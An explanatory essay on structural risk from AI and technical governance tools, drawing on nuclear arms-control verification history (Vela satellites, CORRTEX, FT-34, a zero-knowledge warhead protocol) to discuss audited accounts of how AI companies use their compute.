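# Technical AI governance tools and structural risk from AI

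## What structural risk and technical AI governance mean

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that arises from how people, companies, states and AI systems interact, and that changing one person, one model or one safety control would not have prevented. Technical AI governance is the engineering and analysis that supports the people who make and enforce rules for AI. Its products include records of what a company's chips computed, signed identities for software agents, marks on AI-generated images and software for auditors. The two subjects are related because many structural problems involve parties that cannot check on one another. For example, a government that cannot tell what a rival is doing in its data centres has some reason to assume the worst, and it might act differently if a tool let it check.

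The idea of structural risk entered the discussion of AI in 2019. At the time, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, the malicious user or the careless engineer, and therefore on remedies that work only on that step. They drew a comparison with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so helped to widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, the railways contributed to the harm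 while working as their builders intended.

AI could change the situation of nuclear-armed states in a similar way. Deterrence rests on each state's ability to strike back after a first attack. AI that could track mobile missiles and submarines from sensor data would put that ability in doubt. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

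Structure also influences AI, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

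In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure primarily as a perspective on risk, one that overlaps with older categories such as accidents. The Uber crash can therefore be seen as both an accident and a structural risk, since it involved some incompetence and some bad incentives. (A reader of their post objected that it was hardly an accident, since the engineers must have known that the car would be less safe, and the reply largely accepted the point.) If structure is a perspective, it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a particular danger is due to incentives and how much changing them would reduce it. Some dangers seem to be due almost entirely to incentives. For example, they mention stories in which competent, well-meaning actors hand control to AI systems step by step because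 that is the only way to stay competitive.

### Google DeepMind's definition and exclusion

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned the perspective into a category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the laboratory's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe is among the authors. They divide the danger into four areas:

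- misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it;
- structural risks, which they define as harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems".

The definition of structural risks also requires that no change in one person's behaviour, or in the alignment or safety controls of one system, would have been enough to prevent the harm. Of the two examples from 2019, the nuclear case meets this condition, because a calmer leader in one capital would leave the fear in the other intact. The Uber crash does not, because a single safety control, the brake, would have prevented it. The crash therefore had structural causes but was not a structural risk in DeepMind's sense. Similarly, a tool might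 weaken a structural cause without removing any whole category of harm.

Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe the category differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes unfold slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. Only the earlier description would cover a thousand trading agents wrecking a market in minutes by reacting to one another. It is also more useful for judging remedies, because applying it means asking whether fixing one party would have been enough. The paper's examples vary widely, and include AI companions that distract people from human relationships, the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI systems, and attacks that are easy to deny and so upset the balance between attack and defence.

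Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan for two reasons. Each risk often needs its own approach, and structural risks are much harder for an AI developer to address because a remedy often requires new norms or institutions. They add that people may have to settle by political debate what counts as a solution. They exclude race dynamics, in which each developer or state becomes less cautious for fear that a rival will get ahead, on similar grounds. Still, they say that much of the technical work in their plan will also be relevant to structural risks. For example, if engineers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, regulators could hold models to standards too fuzzy to write down as exact rules.

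This concession is modest because the example concerns a by-product of work on individual models, and a regulator who used it would still have to check whether every developer had complied.

DeepMind has since helped fund research in part of the area it had excluded. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced in June 2026 that the laboratory had joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA in a funding call of up to $10 million. According to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice of the call from the Israeli university Technion, the research should help people understand, evaluate and control the risks of large populations of interacting agents deployed by many different actors. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reports that Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2025 paper, thinks agents that follow other agents'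 instructions create a whole new class of risk. The call covers harms from interactions between AI systems. Research on how agents behave would only indirectly address rivalry between companies or between states, which is a different problem.

### Technical AI governance and its grid

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already listed what new norms and institutions for AI would need: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) named the kind of engineering work that such monitoring requires and surveyed its unsolved problems. They define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI, where governance means the processes and structures through which people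 make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. They compare it to the software that banks and financial supervisors use for compliance and oversight.

Such work can help in three ways. It can identify where governance is needed. For example, someone who follows technical progress in video generation can predict the risk of deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic recordings, and alert lawmakers before they spread. It can also inform a choice among policies, such as whether to make developers register their models or only disclose facts about them, when the better option depends on technical detail. Finally, it can improve policies by providing ways to enforce or comply with them. For example, a reliable way to evaluate a model from its inputs and outputs alone would let outside auditors enforce safety requirements more thoroughly. Most of the tools relevant to structural risk serve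 this last purpose, because a rule that nobody can check gives a cautious company little protection against a careless competitor.

Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are what people must be able to do to govern AI, and the targets are the parts of AI to which those capacities might apply. Two of the capacities, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, span all the targets. The table gives typical entries.

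| Capacity | Data | Compute (processing power) | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Finding problematic training data | Classifying the jobs that chips run | Evaluating models and agents | Measuring effects on society |
| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Providing chips to researchers | Letting outsiders study models | Opening user logs to study |
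| Verification | Checking which data went into a model | Checking where chips are and what they run | Proving that a developer trained a model | Verifiable audits; identifying AI-made content |
| Security | Stopping extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant chips; limits on their use | Preventing theft of models | Detecting attacks on deployed systems |
| Operationalization | Turning policy goals into technical requirements; correcting systems after release | (all targets) | (all targets) | (all targets) |
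| Ecosystem monitoring | Forecasting developments; mapping supply chains and environmental costs | (all targets) | (all targets) | (all targets) |

Assessment means answering an open question, such as what data a developer used to train a model, while verification means trying to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as that the developer used a particular dataset. Verification therefore involves two parties, a prover who makes the claim and a verifier who checks it, and their interests may conflict.

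Compute accounting means recording what all of a company's or data centre's chips were used for. It belongs mainly under the verification of compute. Developers might want to show which chips they trained a model on and for how long, and a cloud provider might want to show that no customer used its chips for a large unreported training run. Compute accounting also requires classifying workloads, the jobs that chips run, which falls under assessment. Cloud companies already collect high-level data about their customers' jobs. Reuel and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can classify jobs reliably from such data, especially when a customer adds noise to its usage or splits one large job among several accounts and providers.

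Content marks fall under the verification of deployment. They include watermarks, which people cannot perceive but a detector program can find, and signed information about a file's origin. Audits fall there too, because users and regulators may want proof that the model in service is the one the auditor examined. Audits also depend on access to models, which ranges from black-box access, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where the auditor can also see the model's internal workings. Deeper access allows a better audit but may expose more of the model to theft.

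The grid has no separate area for agent credentials, which are signed records of which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions, but two entries are closely related. Under assessment, Reuel and colleagues ask how to trace an outcome to the responsible agent when several have interacted. Under security, they ask whether a system could check a user's identity before releasing capabilities that can serve both harmful and legitimate ends. A credential would help with both problems, and it would also matter to third parties that the agent approaches, such as a shop or bank.

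Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical AI governance from AI safety and alignment research because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer, although work on security comes close. An accurate account of a company's computing, for example, does not make its models safe. They also warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for social problems that often depend on values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create further problems. Hardware that reveals large secret training runs could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. They write that solving every problem in their survey would not solve AI governance, and many of the tools they describe are still hypothetical.

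### Computing and cryptographic basics

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. In training, a developer runs the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is using the model with its weights fixed, for example to answer a customer's question. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model first generates many answers to be scored, so much of the computation in the training run is inference.

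AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, do the arithmetic for both. Engineers measure the amount of arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or fragment of a word in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would thus take about 10^26 FLOP. That was the level above which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 69 million hours for the job, and 100,000 such chips would need 29 days. A job of that size takes up buildings and power supplies, which is one reason why people who want to govern AI look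 to compute: chips are easier to count than ideas.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public mathematical function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed size, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a training record while keeping the record itself secret. An inspector who later obtains the record can recompute the hash and compare the two to see whether the file has changed. The hash does not show whether the record was true to begin with.

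Digital signatures establish who vouched for a file. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with the hash of the file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The signature can still be valid if a thief copied the key or if the key's owner unknowingly signed something false.

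Attestation builds these pieces into hardware. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts a program, it computes a hash of the code and signs it, usually together with a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can replay an old response. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against that of the approved program. Many designs add a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the chip where even the machine's owner should be unable to read the data or change the code. The verifier has to trust both the manufacturer and this isolation. Reuel and colleagues note that independent testers have found numerous potential vulnerabilities in such environments on ordinary processors, and that the versions on AI chips had received little independent testing when they wrote.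 A verifier also learns nothing from a chip whose owner never declared it, which limits attestation's use in compute accounting.

An inspector can use these methods to establish small facts, such as whether a file has changed or which program a chip has loaded. But the causes of structural risk lie in what a company expects to lose by waiting, or in what one government fears another is building. Monitoring is also only one of the four conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set for a working norm, and people must still agree on limits and punish those who break them. It is therefore unclear whether the tools affect structural causes at all or only record the results. Another open question is whether AI companies should build the tools. They control many of the chips, keep the logs and employ many of the people who could do the work, but they are also the companies that would be inspected.

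## How nuclear weapons laboratories built arms control verification

The makers of nuclear weapons were once in a partly similar position. From about 1960, Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the American laboratories that developed the weapons, also built instruments to check whether states obeyed limits on them. Their staff knew what a nuclear explosion emits and which features of a warhead had to stay secret. But weapons scientists also made some of the strongest arguments that nobody could check compliance at all.

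### Detecting tests from space

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States watched for violations with a satellite programme called Vela. *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research* (Conner, 1977) is an account of the programme by the leader of a Los Alamos physics group. Several agencies worked out the idea for Vela between 1959 and 1962. They chose Los Alamos to design the detectors because its staff already measured the radiation from American tests. Sandia built the electronic logic that handled the detectors' signals. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the Defense Department, managed the programme, and the Air Force hired the company TRW to build the satellites, according to Sandia Lab News (2023).

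Between 1963 and 1970, six rockets each carried a pair of satellites to an altitude of about 112,000 kilometres, where each satellite had a view of nearly half of the Earth and most of outer space. Their detectors were designed to detect the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that an explosion in space gives off. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that at lower altitudes these interact with the air and produce flashes of light and radio signals. Sandia later helped to design optical sensors to detect the flashes. Natural radiation from the Sun and deep space could set off the detectors or confuse their readings, so the satellites also carried instruments to measure this background. These instruments led to the unexpected discovery of cosmic gamma-ray bursts. Conner reports that the satellites detected many foreign explosions in the atmosphere.

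The laboratories had their own reasons to support the programme. When the United States ratified the treaty, it insisted on several safeguards, including staying ready to resume the banned tests and keeping its nuclear laboratories active. Vela helped with both, because the satellites could also have measured new American tests and the work kept physicists employed. A laboratory could therefore build good verification equipment without wanting the limits on testing to last.

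### Muffled explosions

The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, partly because governments doubted that they could detect them. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring network based on seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, described a way to defeat such a network. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock springs back instead of crushing, and the seismic signal becomes much weaker. Construction engineers claimed that they could build a cavity for a 100-kiloton explosion, which the Geneva network would then have missed. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released roughly 15.)

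Latter was not neutral. He had defended continued testing in a 1958 book with the weapons physicist Edward Teller, and he also worked on weapon design. The DOE Office of Science's *Albert L. Latter, 1964*, which gives the citation for a government award, lists that work beside his work on muffling. But his physics was sound, and a fully muffled explosion can produce a low-frequency signal about 70 times smaller than an unmuffled one. The claim about size held up less well, because by 1988 American government analysts no longer considered it feasible to build a secret cavity for even a 10-kiloton explosion.

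In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian advised his successor as President Eisenhower's science adviser to tell the Geneva conference everything about the "Latter Hole". He also wanted the parties to test it together with nuclear explosions, because he doubted that anything less would convince people. Instead, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the negotiations broke down over the right to inspect sites and then over the number of inspections. The two governments trusted each other so little that it is hard to say how much the muffling argument contributed, but it gave opponents of a ban a technical objection that few outsiders could assess.

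### CORRTEX and the 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Soviet General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the limit applied from March 1976. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Verification was the official reason for much of the delay, but van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that this was largely a pretext.

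Governments originally planned to estimate the yield, the energy released, from distant seismic stations. The method uses a formula of the form

seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction,

where A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The correction matters because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. Without it, a Soviet explosion looks larger than it was. American scientists had seen the effect on their own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. Even so, the Air Force's reviewers chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Washington then spent most of the 1980s accusing Moscow of "likely" violations. Meanwhile, statistical studies found the Soviet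 tests consistent with the limit, and Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, did one of the first.

American officials described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two. This means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading 150 or less is below one in 40, and that a cheat cannot arrange for the error to go its way. Combining independent methods also reduces random error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

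F = K^(1/√Z),

so two methods with a factor of two give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

President Reagan preferred an on-site technique called CORRTEX. The inspecting country's engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the hole that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. Electronics at the surface record how fast the intact part of the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so analysts can estimate the yield by fitting a formula from past American tests to the measurements. Officials expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. However, near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

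In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that they came "at the behest of both governments". They agreed on a trial with one explosion at each country's test site. Each side would measure both explosions with its own shock-wave equipment. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and seven Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room with the director of Los Alamos. The Soviet explosion followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

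Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations, a type of equipment American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140. The State Department said that the test complied. That was reasonable, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test at the limit could produce readings of up to 195 kilotons, but American officials had been less tolerant of similar readings of Soviet tests.

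The experiments still helped the negotiators finish a new protocol, which let each country measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons with shock-wave or seismic methods and inspect the sites of tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the contact with American weapons scientists had mattered more than the measuring procedures. Both had become possible because relations improved under Gorbachev.

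CORRTEX works only if inspectors know about a test in advance and can drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. A complete test ban would depend on detecting them. According to a former Pentagon official quoted by van der Vink and Paine, people in the government who opposed a ban saw this limitation as a virtue, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban. Paine was not neutral either, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. The administration called the office's study flawed but gave no evidence when a committee asked for it.

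The Council had meanwhile arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, so people who did not build weapons did some of the most useful verification work of the decade.

### Inspecting warheads: FT-34

Inspecting a warhead could reveal much more about its design than measuring an explosion does. In 1965 the United States proposed that both superpowers destroy a substantial number of warheads in front of inspectors and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the resulting field test, FT-34, which the United States ran to find out how much such inspections would reveal.

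Between June and October 1967, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes passed through four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons. Military officers with some training in weapons or chemistry played the foreign inspectors. Teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before, while classification experts followed them and counted the secrets revealed. The disarmament agency and the Defense Department shared the cost, and Sandia helped plan the test and analysed the results.

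| What inspectors could use | Classified items exposed | Correct verdicts on all weapons | Fakes identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside appearance, size and weight | 34 | 49% | 3% |
| Access doors and Geiger counters | 41 | 68% | 40% |
| Neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 60 | 75% | 53% |
| X-ray images | 112 | 81% | 62% |

The 49 per cent accuracy was lower than the 56 per cent an inspector would have achieved by calling every item real, since 40 of the 72 were real weapons. At the other end of the range, X-rays exposed more than three times as many secrets, and over a third of the fakes still passed as real.

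Inspectors could work out the secret frequency of one weapon's radar fuze by measuring the antenna on its casing. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis revealed classified information. The plants had made no effort to hide anything, since the purpose was to count what leaked, and the agency thought that a specially built facility could protect most of the classified information. Still, it concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

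The inspectors did even worse when they checked the uranium and plutonium afterwards. They worked in the host's laboratories, where technicians secretly swapped materials or altered the equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment failed or a technician made a mistake. A final team of three professional scientists caught none. The agency therefore recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on. The same concern applies if a data centre's owner supplies the devices that would check what the data centre computes.

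Officials at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had expected little from the exercise. Staff wrote in *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memorandum to the commissioners, that nobody could be sure a weapon was real "short of firing the devices". They added that the government had already decided it did not matter whether real weapons were destroyed, as long as the Soviet Union handed over the agreed amount of material. This was a sensible way to avoid part of the problem, because weighing and analysing uranium is easier than authenticating a bomb, but it would not suit a treaty that limits the number of warheads.

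### Information barriers and the zero-knowledge check

Engineers later tried to avoid the trade-off with information barriers, which are devices or procedures that give an inspector the answer to an agreed question but hide the secret data behind it. For example, a sealed instrument could measure a warhead's radiation, compare it with a stored pattern, and light a green lamp if they match or a red lamp if they don't. But both parties must trust the instrument. The host worries that it secretly records the measurement, and the inspector worries that it contains a hidden switch that turns the lamp green for a fake. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems complex and hard for either side to approve.

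Their alternative, published in full in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), avoids recording the secret. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here, the claim is that a warhead presented for inspection matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

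1. The host works out in secret how many neutrons would reach each detector if a beam passed through the genuine item.
2. The host preloads each detector with the number of counts needed to bring the total to an agreed figure, such as 5,000. Across the whole array the preload forms a kind of photographic negative of the warhead. The host prepares two such arrays, which should be identical.
3. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
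4. The operators send neutrons through both items, and the inspector reads the totals. If the items match and the host was honest, every detector shows about 5,000.

Suppose the genuine warhead adds 3,000 counts at one detector. The host preloads 2,000, so the inspector sees 5,000. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 3,400, for a total of 5,400. Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 71 for a total of 5,000. A difference of 400 is more than five times that, so the inspector would notice it. The inspector can't learn anything about the warhead from the random variation either, as long as the host makes the preload vary in the same way. The total then varies as any 5,000-count measurement would, no matter how much of it came from the preload.

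A dishonest host could disguise the fake by preparing one array with only 1,600 counts, but it would need to know where the inspector will put that array.

| Preload | Total behind the genuine reference | Total behind the fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| 1,600 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

Both totals come to 5,000 only if the 2,000 array goes behind the reference and the 1,600 array behind the fake. The cheat therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in each round and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping five rounds in a row. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

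The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with. The 2014 paper's evidence came from computer simulations of warheads with some material removed. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), and showed that it could tell whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. They did not test it on actual warheads.

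The protocol shows only that two items match, so if the reference is a fake, a matching fake will pass. Inspectors might choose the reference from a missile on active duty, where a state would be unlikely to keep a dummy, but this requires a further agreement about access.

No treaty has adopted the method. Glaser told the Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2014 that arms negotiations had concentrated on missiles, bombers and submarines and had not yet addressed verifying warheads, partly for fear of exposing secrets. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors count warheads on missiles but did not require either country to prove that a warhead was genuine. The obstacle since 2014 seems to be more political than technical, although nobody can be certain until a government tries the method on a real weapon.

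### Weapons laboratories and AI developers

The nuclear case supports the idea that makers of a dangerous technology can build useful checks on it. Los Alamos designed Vela's detectors because it knew what to look for, and AI developers have similar knowledge of training and running large models. The laboratories' work also shows that specialists from rival states can solve measurement problems together before their governments reach a political settlement.

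However, governments paid for and directed the laboratories' work. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff doubted the value of FT-34 but cooperated fully once other agencies decided to hold it. An AI company that doubts the value of a proposed check can decline it unless the law requires it. Unlike the weapons laboratories, an AI company could also lose customers to competitors if a monitor slowed its computers or exposed its methods.

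Another difference is that Los Alamos built the Vela detectors to watch other countries, and the American government wanted them to work because it feared being deceived. An AI company that builds the monitor for its own data centre would be making the instrument used to check its own claims. The nearest nuclear equivalent is FT-34's laboratory tests, in which the host deceived the inspectors 180 times out of 187.

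The analogy would be much closer if a government commissioned AI engineers to build equipment for inspecting other companies or states, and paid a separate team to try to fool it. Some of the engineers could come from outside the AI developers. Glaser and Goldston worked at Princeton and Barak at Microsoft when they designed the zero-knowledge check. The agency that oversees the American weapons laboratories later helped fund the research, and Sandia held an exercise to examine how the idea might work in practice.

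## Audited accounts of how AI companies use their compute

The logs of an AI company's data centres show much of what its chips did, and some researchers want companies to turn these logs into something like financial accounts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that each leading company regularly report what shares of its compute went to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers. Outside auditors, ideally with government support, would check the reports. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants companies to start pacing (deliberately delaying the arrival of AI at a given level of capability) as soon as possible. A company that had slowed down could use the reports to prove it to the others, though the reports wouldn't slow companies down by themselves.

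### From the log to the published shares

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company might produce such an account. The company would first keep a database that records the chip-hours each workload used (one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the user. For a research job, the database would also identify the code and datasets, and any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. For customer traffic, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on that text. It would also hold customers' conversations, except where a contract forbids the company to keep them. An auditor would have to classify those missing conversations without reading them.

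Chips differ in speed, so the company then converts all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates AI developers' computing power, bases this conversion on each chip's advertised rate of 8-bit arithmetic. The rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 1,299 trillion for Amazon's Trainium2, so one Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. These weights can change the result substantially. Suppose a company does research on 50,000 GB200s and serves customers from 50,000 Trainium2s. Research takes half of the compute when measured in raw hours, but 79 per cent when measured in H100-equivalents.

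AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. The company also estimates how long its chips sat idle. The table shows the shares in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure for a company that is not pacing, and what those shares would mean for a company with 100,000 identical chips over a 30-day month.

| Use of compute | Share | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
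| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 46.1 million |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1.4 million |
| Serving customers, all other traffic | 19% | 13.7 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 2.9 million |
| Other research and development | 4% | 2.9 million |
| Idle | 7% | 5.0 million |

Dean and Larsen put capabilities research at 66 per cent of compute, apparently by including the customer traffic that feeds back into training. In their example of a company that is pacing, that share falls to 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent. The company's chips stay busy and earn money, so this kind of slowdown is cheaper than switching them off.

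The company might publish its account every two weeks, with its methods, its chip weights, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category had gone to capabilities research, the chance that none of the 30 projects would be capabilities research would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If a fiftieth had, the chance would be about 55 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at exposing large-scale mislabelling, as long as the descriptions are honest and readers can recognise capabilities research.

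Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law. They want it to move as soon as possible to a document where false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect a chief executive and board facing such liability to check the figures carefully themselves.

### A missing five per cent

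The company with 100,000 chips has to account for

100,000 chips × 720 hours = 72 million chip-hours.

Suppose the entries in its log, including idle time, add up to only 68.4 million. The missing 3.6 million chip-hours are 5 per cent of the total, or what 5,000 chips would supply by running all month. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about a fifth of the H100's advertised rate, the missing hours amount to

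5,000 chips × 720 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two such months would be enough to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which European law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the logging software. A company that wanted to hide something would probably avoid leaving a gap, and could record the hours as idle time instead. Some chips really are idle because they are broken, kept as spares or newly installed, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as power readings, to check the idle time a company reports.

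The calculation also depends on the auditor knowing that the company has 100,000 chips. If the company hid 5,000 of them, it could show the auditor 95,000 chips and a log that accounts for all 68.4 million of their chip-hours. Lifland therefore divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible compute did what the company claims and checking that no other compute exists.

Public information is far too rough for the second part. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Five per cent of the central estimate is 87,000 chips, and the interval is more than ten times as wide. The estimate is this uncertain even though OpenAI, unlike most companies, had published its total power capacity. An auditor would have to work from purchase records and rental contracts, often with several cloud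 providers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute has no equivalent of the accounting principles that let a company combine its dealings with several banks into one set of books.

### Why nearly every pacing rule needs the accounts

Proposals for pacing AI often limit the inputs to research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* begins with a hard cap on a company's total research compute, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on inputs or methods as the most representative form of pacing so far. To enforce a cap on research compute, an auditor needs to know how the company uses its compute. Lifland argues that enforcing rules that don't mention compute requires the same information, because a company could break almost any of them on unmonitored chips.

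A rule might require companies to wait several months before using a new model in their own research. An auditor would have to separate internal jobs from customer traffic and confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model. They would also have to check that the company isn't getting the same research done through a model it sells to outsiders, or through another company's model. If a regulator had to approve large training runs, someone would have to confirm that no unapproved run was under way elsewhere. Even a rule that required a company to monitor its AI agents could fail if the company switched off the monitoring on hidden chips.

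Lifland makes an exception for extreme measures such as shutting down the chips. A rule that only delayed the public release of models would also be easier to check from outside, but ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because capabilities would keep growing inside the company. The argument is therefore strongest for rules about what companies do internally, which are the rules that would slow development.

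Lifland also argues that regulators should slow research as well as large training runs. Suppose they postponed a run for six months, and the company's researchers doubled the efficiency of its training methods in that time. The postponed run would then achieve as much as one with twice the compute would have before. He calls this build-up of unused improvements a software overhang. It could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when regulators allow training again, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. To avoid an overhang, regulators would have to limit thousands of small experiments, which are much harder to spot than one huge training run.

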